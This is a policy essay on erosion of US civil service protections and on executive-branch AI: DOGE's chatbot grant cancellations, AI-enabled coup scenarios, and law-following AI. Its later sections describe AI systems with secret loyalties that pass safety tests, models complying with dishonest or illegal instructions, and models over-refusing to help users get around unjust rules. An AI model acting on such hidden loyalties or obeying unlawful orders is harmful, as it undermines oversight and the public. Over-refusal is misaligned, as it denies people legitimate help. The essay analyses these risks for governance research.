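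The order of 3 June 2026 then moved the first posts. Agencies had seven days to notify the people in them, but OPM (2026) told agencies to date the change from the day the order was signed. An official could therefore have lost protection up to a week before being notified.

### One dismissal under two sets of rules

Suppose a career budget director at a health agency tells her superiors that moving money between two programmes would be illegal, and refuses to approve it. The agency's leaders want to dismiss her. This hypothetical case illustrates real rules.

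| | With ordinary protections | In Schedule Policy/Career |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency must normally give her 30 days' notice and its reasons, and let her reply. | The agency can dismiss her at once and need not give a reason. |
| Appeal | She can appeal to the board, where the agency has to support its case with evidence. | She cannot appeal to the board. |
| Complaint of retaliation | The Office of Special Counsel can investigate and ask the board to pause the dismissal. | The agency's own general counsel reviews the complaint. |
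| Court | She can take the board's decision to a federal appeals court. | She can sue, but it is unclear what right a court would enforce. |

The change in the third row comes from OPM's rule (Defense One, 2026). This change matters most in this example because the general counsel works for the accused leaders and may have advised them that the transfer was legal.

Her agency still has one reason to explain her dismissal. The June order seems to entitle her to severance pay unless the agency states in writing that it dismissed her for misconduct or poor performance.

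The order also sets up a separate bonus pool for officials in the schedule. The same leaders can therefore reward an official for outstanding work or dismiss her without a hearing, and she knows this when she decides whether to object.

### The government's case

In the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, Trump argues that presidents rely on senior officials to carry out the programme voters chose, so being able to remove those who perform badly is essential to democratic self-government. In his 2025 order, he also complained of career staff who had resisted and undermined their leaders' policies. MeriTalk quotes OPM's director, Scott Kupor, as saying the change is "very much about accountability".

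Part of this argument is hard to dispute. An unelected official who quietly delays a lawful policy because she dislikes it is overruling the voters. The White House also cites surveys in which barely two fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could remove a serious underperformer. Two thirds of senior executives said their agencies rarely or never reassigned or dismissed weak managers.

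However, these surveys measure what managers believe about the whole civil service, so they are evidence for a quicker dismissal procedure for everyone. They do not show that officials who work on policy are worse than the rest, or that removing bad ones requires taking whistleblowers' complaints away from an outside investigator.

The administration denies that it wants a partisan civil service. Agencies must still fill posts in the schedule on merit, and the administration's rules forbid loyalty tests. Under Trump's order, officials need not support the president personally or politically, but they must "faithfully implement administration policies to the best of their ability" or risk dismissal. In practice, it may be difficult to distinguish this duty from political loyalty. A manager could describe the budget director's legal objection as a failure to implement policy, and no outside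 body would check that claim.

Hiring practice has also made the ban on loyalty tests less convincing. Agencies began asking job applicants to write four short essays, including one on how they would help advance the president's orders and priorities. Unions sued over what they call the "loyalty question". In June 2026, three months after the hearing, they were still waiting for a decision (Wagner 2026, *Unions urge court to force ruling in ‘loyalty question’ lawsuit*).

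### Which posts have moved

The law professor Nick Bednar, who opposes the schedule, gives the most detailed account in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). He built a dataset from the order's 229-page appendix, which lists more than 4,800 positions in 54 major agencies. Several people can hold the same position. Kupor told reporters that 97 percent of the positions were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary pay scale.

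The order affects some agencies far more than others. The White House budget office moved 137 positions and has only 518 employees, while the Agriculture Department moved 81 and has more than 74,000. The budget office works closely with the president on policy, so its high share is easier to defend than some others. But it also withheld funding from the inspectors general's council in 2025, and its staff would be among the first to know if a similar decision broke the law.

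Bednar found many posts in procurement, human resources and budgeting, which involve managing agencies' internal work more than setting policy. He also found posts for lawyers, and for epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He concedes that a job title is weak evidence of what someone does, and some of these people may well advise on policy. But an agency would normally consult its lawyers and personnel managers before dismissing someone, so control over them makes it easier to control other employees.

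The American order is much narrower than the decree at Venezuela's deposit insurance agency, which reclassified every employee. Trump's order lists positions, not people, and an agency head who wants to add positions must explain each request in writing.

The first transfer, of about 8,000 people, was also "more restrained than expected", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026). Bednar suspects that the administration began with senior managers because they best fit the words of the statute, and that it would add less obvious posts after winning in court. But expansion began before any court had ruled. In August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert, and an employee quoted in Heckman's *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (2026) said the effort was "moving relatively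 fast". Wagner's *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (2026) reported the same month that agencies were advertising vacancies as already in the schedule or planned for it.

The appendix has not made the scope of the transfer clear to outsiders. In July more than 50 Democratic members of Congress asked for better information, and Wagner (2026) called the administration's public documentation scant in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*.

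### Do protected civil services work better?

Research gives the critics some support, though less than they sometimes claim. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) compared US federal programmes run by political appointees with those run by career officials, using management scores assigned by George W. Bush's budget office. The appointees were better educated on average and had more varied experience, but their programmes scored lower. Career managers had spent longer in their agencies, which was associated with better scores. Bush's staff had little reason to mark his appointees down, so partisan scoring probably does not explain the result, but presidents may have sent appointees to programmes that were harder to run.

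Evidence from Brazil deals better with that problem. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco, 2022) compares towns where the governing party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. A change of party led to more replacements among school staff and lowered pupils' test scores by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. The effect is small, but it came from replacing people in ordinary public jobs, which merit systems are supposed to prevent.

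The Pendleton Act itself has a weaker record. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2024) studied the customs offices where the act introduced exams. The new employees had better professional backgrounds and stayed longer, but the offices did not collect revenue more cheaply.

None of these studies examined merit hiring combined with at-will dismissal, which is what Schedule Policy/Career creates. If agencies rarely use the new power to dismiss, turnover may hardly change. Measures of efficiency would also miss the harm that matters most for oversight. A department could carry out instructions faster because its officials had stopped questioning illegal ones.

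### The lawsuits over the schedule

As of mid-October 2026, the dockets of the two oldest lawsuits against the schedule showed no ruling on whether it is lawful. The National Treasury Employees Union sued in Washington on the day Trump revived the plan. That case waited for OPM's rule and then for the June order, and on 7 October the government asked the judge to dismiss it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*. In the other case, in Maryland, the plaintiffs asked in March to update their complaint, and the Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump* records no decision on that request.

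In the 2025 Maryland case, the government argued that nobody could sue yet because it might never apply the policy to anyone. That argument was reasonable then, but it is harder to maintain now that the order has named thousands of posts.

The main dispute is over what Congress meant by "policy-making" and the other job descriptions in the exception. Protect Democracy's *Nonprofit groups file amended complaint in suit to preserve merit-based civil service* (2026) announced a revised challenge by a whistleblowers' group and an association of federal employees and retirees. The groups' filing, published by Protect Democracy as *Amended Complaint* (2026), argues that Congress wrote the exception for political appointees and never allowed the president to use it against career staff. The administration's guidance, by contrast, includes people who merely view or circulate proposed regulations.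 On that reading, almost anyone in a policy office could qualify, and it is hard to see what purpose the statute's limit would serve.

The plaintiffs have two other legal arguments. In an earlier case, a federal appeals court held that OPM could exempt posts from the ordinary hiring system only when "necessary" for "conditions of good administration". Trump's order repeats this wording in one sentence that covers every post in the appendix. A judge would have to decide whether that is enough, and whether the test applies to the president. Employees may also have a constitutional right to a hearing before losing protections they already held. Bednar thinks such arguments are serious but expects the Supreme Court to be more hostile to them than the lower courts.

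### Dismissals under Article II

The administration has also dismissed career officials without using the schedule, citing Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers. These dismissals rely on unitary executive theory. The narrower form of the theory requires only that agency heads answer to the president, who can remove them. The broader form covers anyone who exercises executive power, so a statute that protects an ordinary federal prosecutor from dismissal could also be unconstitutional.

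Maurene Comey, a prosecutor in Manhattan, is the best-known case. Her father, James Comey, directed the FBI until Trump fired him in 2017 and has criticised the president since. By her account, her office asked her on 15 July 2025 to lead a major public corruption case. The next day the Justice Department dismissed her by email "[p]ursuant to Article II", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*. An activist who had demanded her dismissal online took credit for it.

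The government said Comey should have gone to the Merit Systems Protection Board instead of a court. Judge Jesse Furman disagreed in April 2026. He reasoned that Congress had set up the appeals system for dismissals under the civil service laws, and the government had relied only on the Constitution to dismiss Comey. Congress had not thought about such dismissals in 1978 "because they were not a thing", he wrote in a passage quoted by the SDNY Blog, and he had found no example of one between the Pendleton Act and the 1978 reform. Because the government refused to give an ordinary reason for the dismissal, Comey could go straight to a federal judge, which civil servants normally cannot do.

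On 26 October Furman ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. Whisnant (2026), in *Obama judge rebukes Trump DOJ over firing of James Comey’s daughter*, reports that Furman ordered retroactive reinstatement with back pay up to 20 December 2025, by which time she appeared to have taken another job. He has yet to decide whether the dismissal also violated her freedom of speech.

*YES!!! Court Rules that Firing of Maurene Comey was Illegal!* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Furman's reasoning, in which he rejects only the broader form of the theory. Comey was an "inferior officer", meaning she worked under a more senior official. Furman held that Congress may limit the removal of such officers as long as they report to someone the president can dismiss at will. On this view, presidents can control prosecutors through the attorney general without being able to dismiss each one personally.

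His ruling would not by itself help officials in Schedule Policy/Career. The government ignored Comey's protections, whereas the president claims to have removed these officials' protections under powers that Congress gave him. But Article II could become an issue in both disputes, because OPM's rule also suggests that protecting some policy-making officials is unconstitutional. The government may fall back on that argument if judges reject its reading of the statute.

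Other courts are considering challenges to similar dismissals, many involving immigration judges, who decide deportation cases but work for the Justice Department. In June a full federal appeals court agreed to hear one such challenge, a step it reserves for its most important cases (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). On 4 December Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* that another could go ahead.

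### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court had by then accepted the narrower form of the theory almost completely. Its ruling of 29 June concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In 1935, after President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed the FTC member William Humphrey over policy differences, the Court held in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that Congress could allow the president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It described the commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, and therefore outside the president's full control. Congress gave dozens of other commissions similar protection.

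Later justices doubted that description, and from 2010 a series of rulings reduced the precedent's reach. When Trump dismissed the FTC member Rebecca Slaughter in 2025, lower courts still sided with her because the precedent concerned the very same agency. The Supreme Court overruled it by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts's argument, as set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), has four steps:

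1. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to one person, the president.
2. Anyone else who uses that power must therefore answer to the president.
3. They answer to the president only if the president can remove them at will.
4. The FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in court.

Roberts also relied on a 1789 law. When the first Congress created the first three departments, it decided who should keep a department's papers if the president removed its head. The majority took this as evidence that Congress thought presidents already had the power to remove such officials.

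Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, mainly attacked the third step. The Constitution has no clause about the president's power to remove officials, the delegates who wrote it did not debate the subject, and early judges and commentators disagreed about it. Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She thought a record this mixed gave the Court little basis for certainty, and she predicted "chaos" as lower courts tried to work out which officials were still protected.

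The majority has a strong case that the FTC's work is executive, since the agency sues companies and enforces rules. It also has a democratic argument, because voters who dislike a commission's decisions cannot vote its members out, and before this ruling the president they elected could not remove them for those decisions either. But neither argument shows that the president must be able to remove commissioners at will. A president who can dismiss them for neglect or misconduct already has some control, and the Court had found that sufficient for 90 years.

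The ruling formally decides only the FTC's case. The Congressional Research Service thinks it probably also lets the president remove members of bodies such as the National Labor Relations Board and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission at will. The Court left the question of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, for later and did not directly address inferior officers. Civil servants' job security rests largely on nineteenth-century rulings about such officers, so a later case could put it at risk.

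### The Federal Reserve exception

The Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day and reached the opposite result for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook in August 2025, alleging that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office, which she denied. The justices upheld the for-cause protection of Fed governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". In an order a year earlier, they had traced this tradition to the first two national banks, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816.

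The practical case for exempting the Federal Reserve is strong, because a president who could dismiss its governors could press them to cut interest rates before an election, and the resulting inflation would come later. But presidents could also gain from controlling the agencies that license broadcasters or police campaign finance, and those agencies aren't exempt. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only monetary policy deserved an exception. The Federal Reserve also writes and enforces rules for private banks, which looks much like what the majority called executive power at the FTC. The central bank's history does distinguish it from other agencies, but it doesn't explain why the reasoning in *Slaughter* shouldn't apply to the bank too.

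### Where a complaint can go now

The holding in *Slaughter* did not name the Merit Systems Protection Board. The board should arguably be treated differently, because the Court defined executive power partly as carrying out Congress's instructions "against private parties", and the board mostly judges disputes between the government and its own employees. So far, that argument has not protected the board's members. Trump dismissed one of them, Cathy Harris, in February 2025, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal that December. He also dismissed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, who dropped his lawsuit a month later after an early ruling against him.

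An ordinary civil servant who reports wrongdoing can therefore still complain to the Office of Special Counsel and appeal to the board, but the president can now in practice remove the people in charge of both. The budget director in Schedule Policy/Career cannot go to either. Her agency's lawyers will consider her complaint instead, and some of them may also be in the schedule.

Judges with life tenure can still review the board's decisions, which is an important safeguard. But most employees have to go through the board first, and if it can't rule, they can be left without a decision. One dismissed official argued that she should be able to go straight to court because Trump's removal of a board member had left the board without a quorum, the minimum number of members needed to decide cases. She argued that this defeated the purpose of the 1978 Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation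 Clearinghouse's summary of *Comans v. Executive Office of the President*.

Together, the government's positions let the president dismiss an official and choose who will judge the dismissal. Each position has a respectable argument behind it: presidents need responsive policy staff, the Constitution puts one person in charge of the executive, and Congress meant most personnel disputes to go to the board first. Voters are unlikely to hear about a budget director's complaint that never leaves her agency, which weakens the reply defenders could make that voters can judge the president.

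Congress can still change much of this. The Saving the Civil Service Act, a bill before both chambers, would limit the executive's power to reclassify posts. Congress could also take back powers it gave to commissions on the understanding that the commissions would be independent, though Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that doing so might require a veto-proof majority.

The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring a commission to have a quorum before it can act, so that the Senate could stop a body full of the president's allies by refusing to confirm nominees. This could work when the Senate wants to block a regulator's new rules. It would be a poor remedy for the appeals board, because the dismissals the board should be reviewing stay in force when it cannot act.

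## AI in the executive branch: when software replaces officials

A president who dismisses an official under Schedule Policy/Career still has to find a replacement, who may object to the same order. Executive AI (AI systems that carry out or supervise the work of the executive branch) could make the replacement unnecessary. US agencies have not replaced officials with AI in this way. But in 2025 a small White House team used a chatbot to help cancel more than 1,400 grants, and in 2026 the Defense Department blacklisted an AI company that refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose.

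### What agencies report

Federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 inventory, which the White House budget office published in April 2026, contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105 percent in a year, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts only 41 agencies and growth of 69 percent. The growth rates differ mainly because the budget office counts 1,757 uses for the earlier year and Brookings counts about 2,100.

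Many of the US federal government's AI uses are still only planned. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies class 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. They are supposed to describe how they test and monitor these systems and how people can appeal. Brookings found that agencies had not provided some of the required information for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed.

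An agency can also decide that a use is not high-impact. Between 2024 and 2025 agencies downgraded 32 uses that they had flagged as affecting rights or safety, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases they said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. In August 2026 OPM, the government's personnel office, told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact either, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). An official who signs whatever the software proposes could therefore keep a system out of the high-impact category.

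### What DOGE did with AI

The inventory leaves out the Department of Government Efficiency's (DOGE) use of AI. Trump set up DOGE, under the businessman Elon Musk, in 2025 to cut waste. The best-documented case concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholarship and public history. A DOGE employee gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the endowment's grants and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He testified that he had not defined DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The answers went into a spreadsheet beside the recommendations of the endowment's staff, and in April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants.

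In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no legal authority to direct them. The Miami Herald's *DOGE slammed by judge for AI use in cutting $100 million* reports that she found "not a scintilla of evidence" of any meaningful review of ChatGPT's reasons. The government had argued that any sorting of the grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected* quotes McMahon's reply that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument".

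The evidence about AI and federal staff is weaker. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, says that DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. He says DOGE then asked employees to list their weekly accomplishments and used AI to assess whether their work was critical. He warns that DOGE could use the same technology to assess loyalty or dissent, but does not claim that it did.

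Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* (April 2025) cited two unnamed people who said Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that DOGE was using AI to search staff communications for hostility to Trump or Musk. Reuters could not confirm the claim. The EPA told Reuters it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE, which did not directly answer the allegation. It told the Daily Beast that the report was "categorically false" (*Musk's DOGE Goons Accused of Using Secret Weapon*). The monitoring remains unproven, but even a rumour of it could make staff more careful about what they write.

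In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE. She found that the government had not credibly explained why DOGE needed personal information to modernise the agency, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026).

Congress's audit office, GAO, spent 18 months trying to establish what DOGE could see at six agencies. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the agencies, but GAO could not determine how much access they had. The other two agencies did not answer its questions about access. One agency's lawyer disputed GAO's authority to carry out an audit requested by a committee's senior opposition member. GAO replied that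 it had ample authority and had routinely obtained such information. If auditors cannot find out which databases a team of people could open, they will struggle to find out what an AI system did with the contents.

### Fewer refusals and fewer leaks

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, argue that further advances in AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts unless someone prevents it. They point out that officials can have legal, political and moral reasons to refuse an order. US law protects civil servants who refuse to break the law, and those who obey an illegal order may face prosecution under a later president. AI systems have none of these reasons by default, and the three lawyers expect agencies to optimise them to obey their superiors, and ultimately the president.

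Leaks would also become rarer. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. In Peru, Montesinos's bookkeeper took the tape that brought down the government. Software doing the same job would not have taken it. Agencies will have to design executive AI to protect official secrets, so leaders might give it their most controversial work.

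An executive with AI could also act before a court can intervene. Judges can stop an action under way, but once it is complete, the victims have to seek a remedy, which is harder to get from the federal government. In a small example, McMahon ruled on the humanities grants about 13 months after DOGE's officials had cancelled them. An AI agent could also act online without revealing that it worked for the government. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of hacking a rival politician, where victims might never learn whom to sue.

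In national security, secrecy adds to these problems. Rozenshtein uses the law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" because even an AI system's designers may be unable to explain its output, and classification hides the system from almost everyone else. In his hypothetical, an American system detects a foreign probe of the power grid and disrupts the other country's military networks within three minutes. The president learns of this at breakfast and congressional leaders from the news. The president has lost control too, which somewhat undercuts the idea that AI always strengthens the chief executive.

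### A model of the president's preferences

A president can pay attention to perhaps 20 or 30 issues, by Rozenshtein's estimate, while nearly 3 million employees decide everything else. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts that checks every memo against the president's likely wishes. Supporters of unitary executive theory have mostly fought over the power to dismiss officials. A model like this could give the president control without dismissing anybody, by correcting officials' work before it leaves their agency.

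Much of that power might go to the staff who train the model instead of the president. If the president has never thought about a rule on organic labels, the model can only guess what the president would want, and the staff can influence that guess. Rozenshtein suggests that the president could check a sample of decisions, but a few dozen would reveal little about millions of others.

AI could also remove discretion that Congress took for granted. Legislators often set harsh penalties assuming that prosecutors will pursue only the serious cases. A system that found every visa overstay and started proceedings against each person would make the law much more severe without any official breaking it. Rozenshtein admits that courts might prefer this, because treating identical violations identically, as a machine would, is in one sense fairer. He also worries about government propaganda and about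 emergency powers, which constant AI-enabled attacks might make permanent.

### Why the number of people matters

Requiring many officials to take part in a plan can be a safeguard even when each is unlikely to resist. Suppose a leader wants to carry out an illegal plan in secret, and each official who has to take part has a 2 percent chance of refusing or disclosing it, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* officials does so is 0.98ⁿ, which falls as *n* grows.

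| Who carries out the plan | Chance that nobody refuses or discloses it |
|---|---|
| 100 officials | 13% |
| 20 officials | 67% |
| 5 officials | 90% |
| Any number of copies of one AI model | 98% |

The last row assumes that the AI model also has a 2 percent chance of refusing and that all its copies respond alike, so a hundred copies provide no more protection than one.

Real officials do not decide independently, because one person's refusal can encourage others. Leaders also choose whom to involve. If a leader picked 100 people so loyal that each had only a 0.2 percent chance of refusing or disclosing the plan, rather than 2 percent, the chance that none of them would do either would rise from 13 to 82 percent. Replacing officials with loyalists can therefore achieve much of what replacing them with AI would, as governments have long known. One leak can expose the whole plan, whereas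 a leader who meets one refusal may ask somebody else.

Copies of a model don't always behave the same way, since their output varies with the wording of the request and partly at random. This mostly helps the leader, who can reword a refused instruction and try again, usually without anyone else finding out. But if a model refuses reliably, all its copies will refuse, and the leader cannot find a more obliging one. A single well-designed model could in principle be a better safeguard than a hundred nervous officials, as long as the leader cannot alter or replace it.

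### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, takes the argument to its extreme. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which a leader or small group relies on AI for work that would otherwise need many human supporters. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials. The report describes three ways in which AI could remove that need:

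- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally.
- Someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty, which would pass safety tests and later act for that person.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

Building AI to be openly loyal to a head of state most closely resembles the cases of erosion since the 1990s. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI across the executive branch will put presidential directives first and only minimally check whether they are legal. The press objects and some officials resign, but the courts let it proceed. In another, the armed forces train robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict.

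Forethought expects officials and the public to press for legal limits, so it does not think AI systems will be slavishly loyal by default. It also said in 2025 that all three dangers depended on AI far more advanced than existed then. AI has improved a great deal since, but the first two dangers also require governments and armies to deploy it in important posts, and the federal inventory shows little sign of that. The argument for acting early is that such a change might be very hard to reverse. Protesters and strikers have leverage over a government because it needs people to work for it, and they would have much less if AI could do that work instead.

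### How AI models respond to improper instructions

Experiments provide some evidence on whether machines are more obedient than people. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead give a machine a broad goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five were honest.

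In further experiments, participants wrote instructions for either another person or a large language model. People followed fully dishonest instructions less than half the time, while the models followed them in most cases. Task-specific warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

Lying about a die roll is very different from carrying out an illegal order, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The result about broad goals is more likely to remain true, because it concerns how people behave. Someone who tells a machine to maximise profit never has to ask it to lie. Similarly, a leader could tell a system to "cut waste" without giving an illegal instruction that anyone could refuse or later quote in court.

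Models do much better when the request is obviously illegal. In a test described in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), most models refused more than 90 percent of requests that violated the laws of war, and the best refused over 98 percent. The paper calls this ability fragile because it may fail in long conversations or in systems that act largely on their own. Official wrongdoing is also seldom as obvious as a war crime. For example, whether an instruction to move money between two programmes is legal may depend on a statute that nobody has mentioned to the model.

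In a newer test, *Blind Refusal* (2026), language models had the opposite problem. They refused to help users evade rules even when the rules were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A high refusal rate is therefore not a sufficient safeguard, because the same model might carry out an unlawful gag order and refuse to help a civil servant get around it.

### Replies to the argument

The government is adopting AI slowly, as O'Keefe and colleagues concede. Brookings found a cautious culture, inflexible budgets and a shortage of specialists. Since the start of 2025, the government had advertised only 160 full-time posts that explicitly required AI expertise. Slow adoption makes it unlikely that AI will replace whole departments soon, but it offers less protection against misuse by a few people, since the DOGE employee who screened the grants needed only a chatbot and a spreadsheet.

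Rozenshtein and his co-authors also accept that AI could improve public services and that presidents have a legitimate interest in seeing their policies carried out. AI that carried out those policies promptly would give voters more of what they chose. But this only justifies obeying lawful orders. The president's election does not authorize him to break laws passed by Congress, whose members were also elected. A system built to follow his preferences is not designed to distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones.

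AI can also leave better evidence than people do. An official who cancels a grant out of prejudice can hide the motive, but McMahon could read what DOGE had asked ChatGPT and what it answered. But such logs are useful only if the government keeps them and outsiders can get them. The humanities groups got theirs by suing, while GAO asked agencies for information for 18 months and got little. Reuters' source also said DOGE used Signal, an app that can be set to delete messages.

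Oversight bodies could use AI as well. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could design executive AI to comply automatically with court orders or to report abuses to Congress. They also ask whether AI could audit secret systems without revealing their contents, or give whistleblowers an untraceable way to contact inspectors general. These are still research questions. Better software could help a court or an understaffed inspector's office work faster, but it would not have helped GAO get records from the agencies that refused to hand them over.

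### Law-following AI and Anthropic's constitution

Law-following AI is AI designed to refuse illegal instructions, whoever gives them. It would restore some of the protection lost when software replaces an official. It also answers part of the democratic objection, because the limits come from legislators and courts rather than the private opinions of a programmer or civil servant.

Rozenshtein lists AI that follows the law among his remedies but points out that nobody has settled how to teach a model what that means. Lawyers disagree about the law in most cases that matter. A system that refused whenever there was doubt would be useless, but making it defer to the government's lawyers would leave it easy to control. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this danger when they ask how to keep the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, from approving harmful uses of AI through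 biased opinions.

Law-following AI would also do little against autocratic legalism. When Hungary lowered its judges' retirement age, an AI system in the justice ministry would have found a valid statute and prepared the retirement letters. In Venezuela, by contrast, such a system might have refused to help a manager dismiss people for signing a lawful petition.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a broader standard. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and acts openly. The constitution also recognises that laws may fail to prevent such abuses or may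 change to permit them, so it covers cases that an AI that only follows the law would miss.

The broader standard requires a more contestable judgement. Thoughtful people disagree about whether Hungary's new government acted legitimately when it removed President Sulyok, and many would not want a company's model to settle the question by refusing to draft the amendment. Claude's constitution also limits what the model may do about a bad order. It may decline to take part, but it should not undermine legitimate human oversight and, at least for now, should not report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. This caution is reasonable, since a model that wrongly accused people could do a lot of harm, but it rules out leaks, which were the protection that mattered most in Peru.

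Anthropic's constitution applies only to Claude models offered for general use. Anthropic could train a specialised model for a government customer under different rules, and outsiders might not know what they were.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Suppliers can also write limits into their contracts. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72 percent of deployed federal AI uses for which agencies reported the developer, so suppliers' terms could affect much of what the government does. In 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, tested how well such terms hold up.

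Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. On 3 March he formally declared its products a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered their removal within 180 days.

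Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation", a phrase quoted in Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems.

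The government can reasonably object when a supplier decides which lawful operations may use its product, because elected leaders answer for military decisions and the supplier does not. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, also worried that constrained models might shut down unexpectedly during an operation. He thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block functions the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights.

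The department could have bought from someone else without declaring Anthropic a risk, and few would have objected. Besides ending a contract, the designation has cost Anthropic billions of dollars in lost business, according to the company, and other suppliers will have noticed. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

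The majority's reasoning could also create difficulties for law-following AI. If a department may exclude a model because its maker might build in unwanted refusals, the department could raise the same objection to a model that refuses orders that appear illegal. Although the department would say it wants only lawful uses, its own lawyers would usually decide first what is lawful, and a supplier that disagreed would now know it risked exclusion.

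### Who would enforce the limits

Each limit depends on someone outside the leader's control who can discover a violation and do something about it.

| Limit | Who could enforce it | How an executive might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A statute requiring law-following AI | Courts and auditors, if they can inspect the system | Veto the statute, read it narrowly or classify the system |
| Refusals trained into a model | The developer | Use another model or order a special version |
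| Contract terms | The supplier, by suing or ending the service | Insist on "any lawful use" or exclude the supplier |
| A rule that a person must approve each decision | Courts and inspectors general, usually afterwards | Appoint someone who approves everything |

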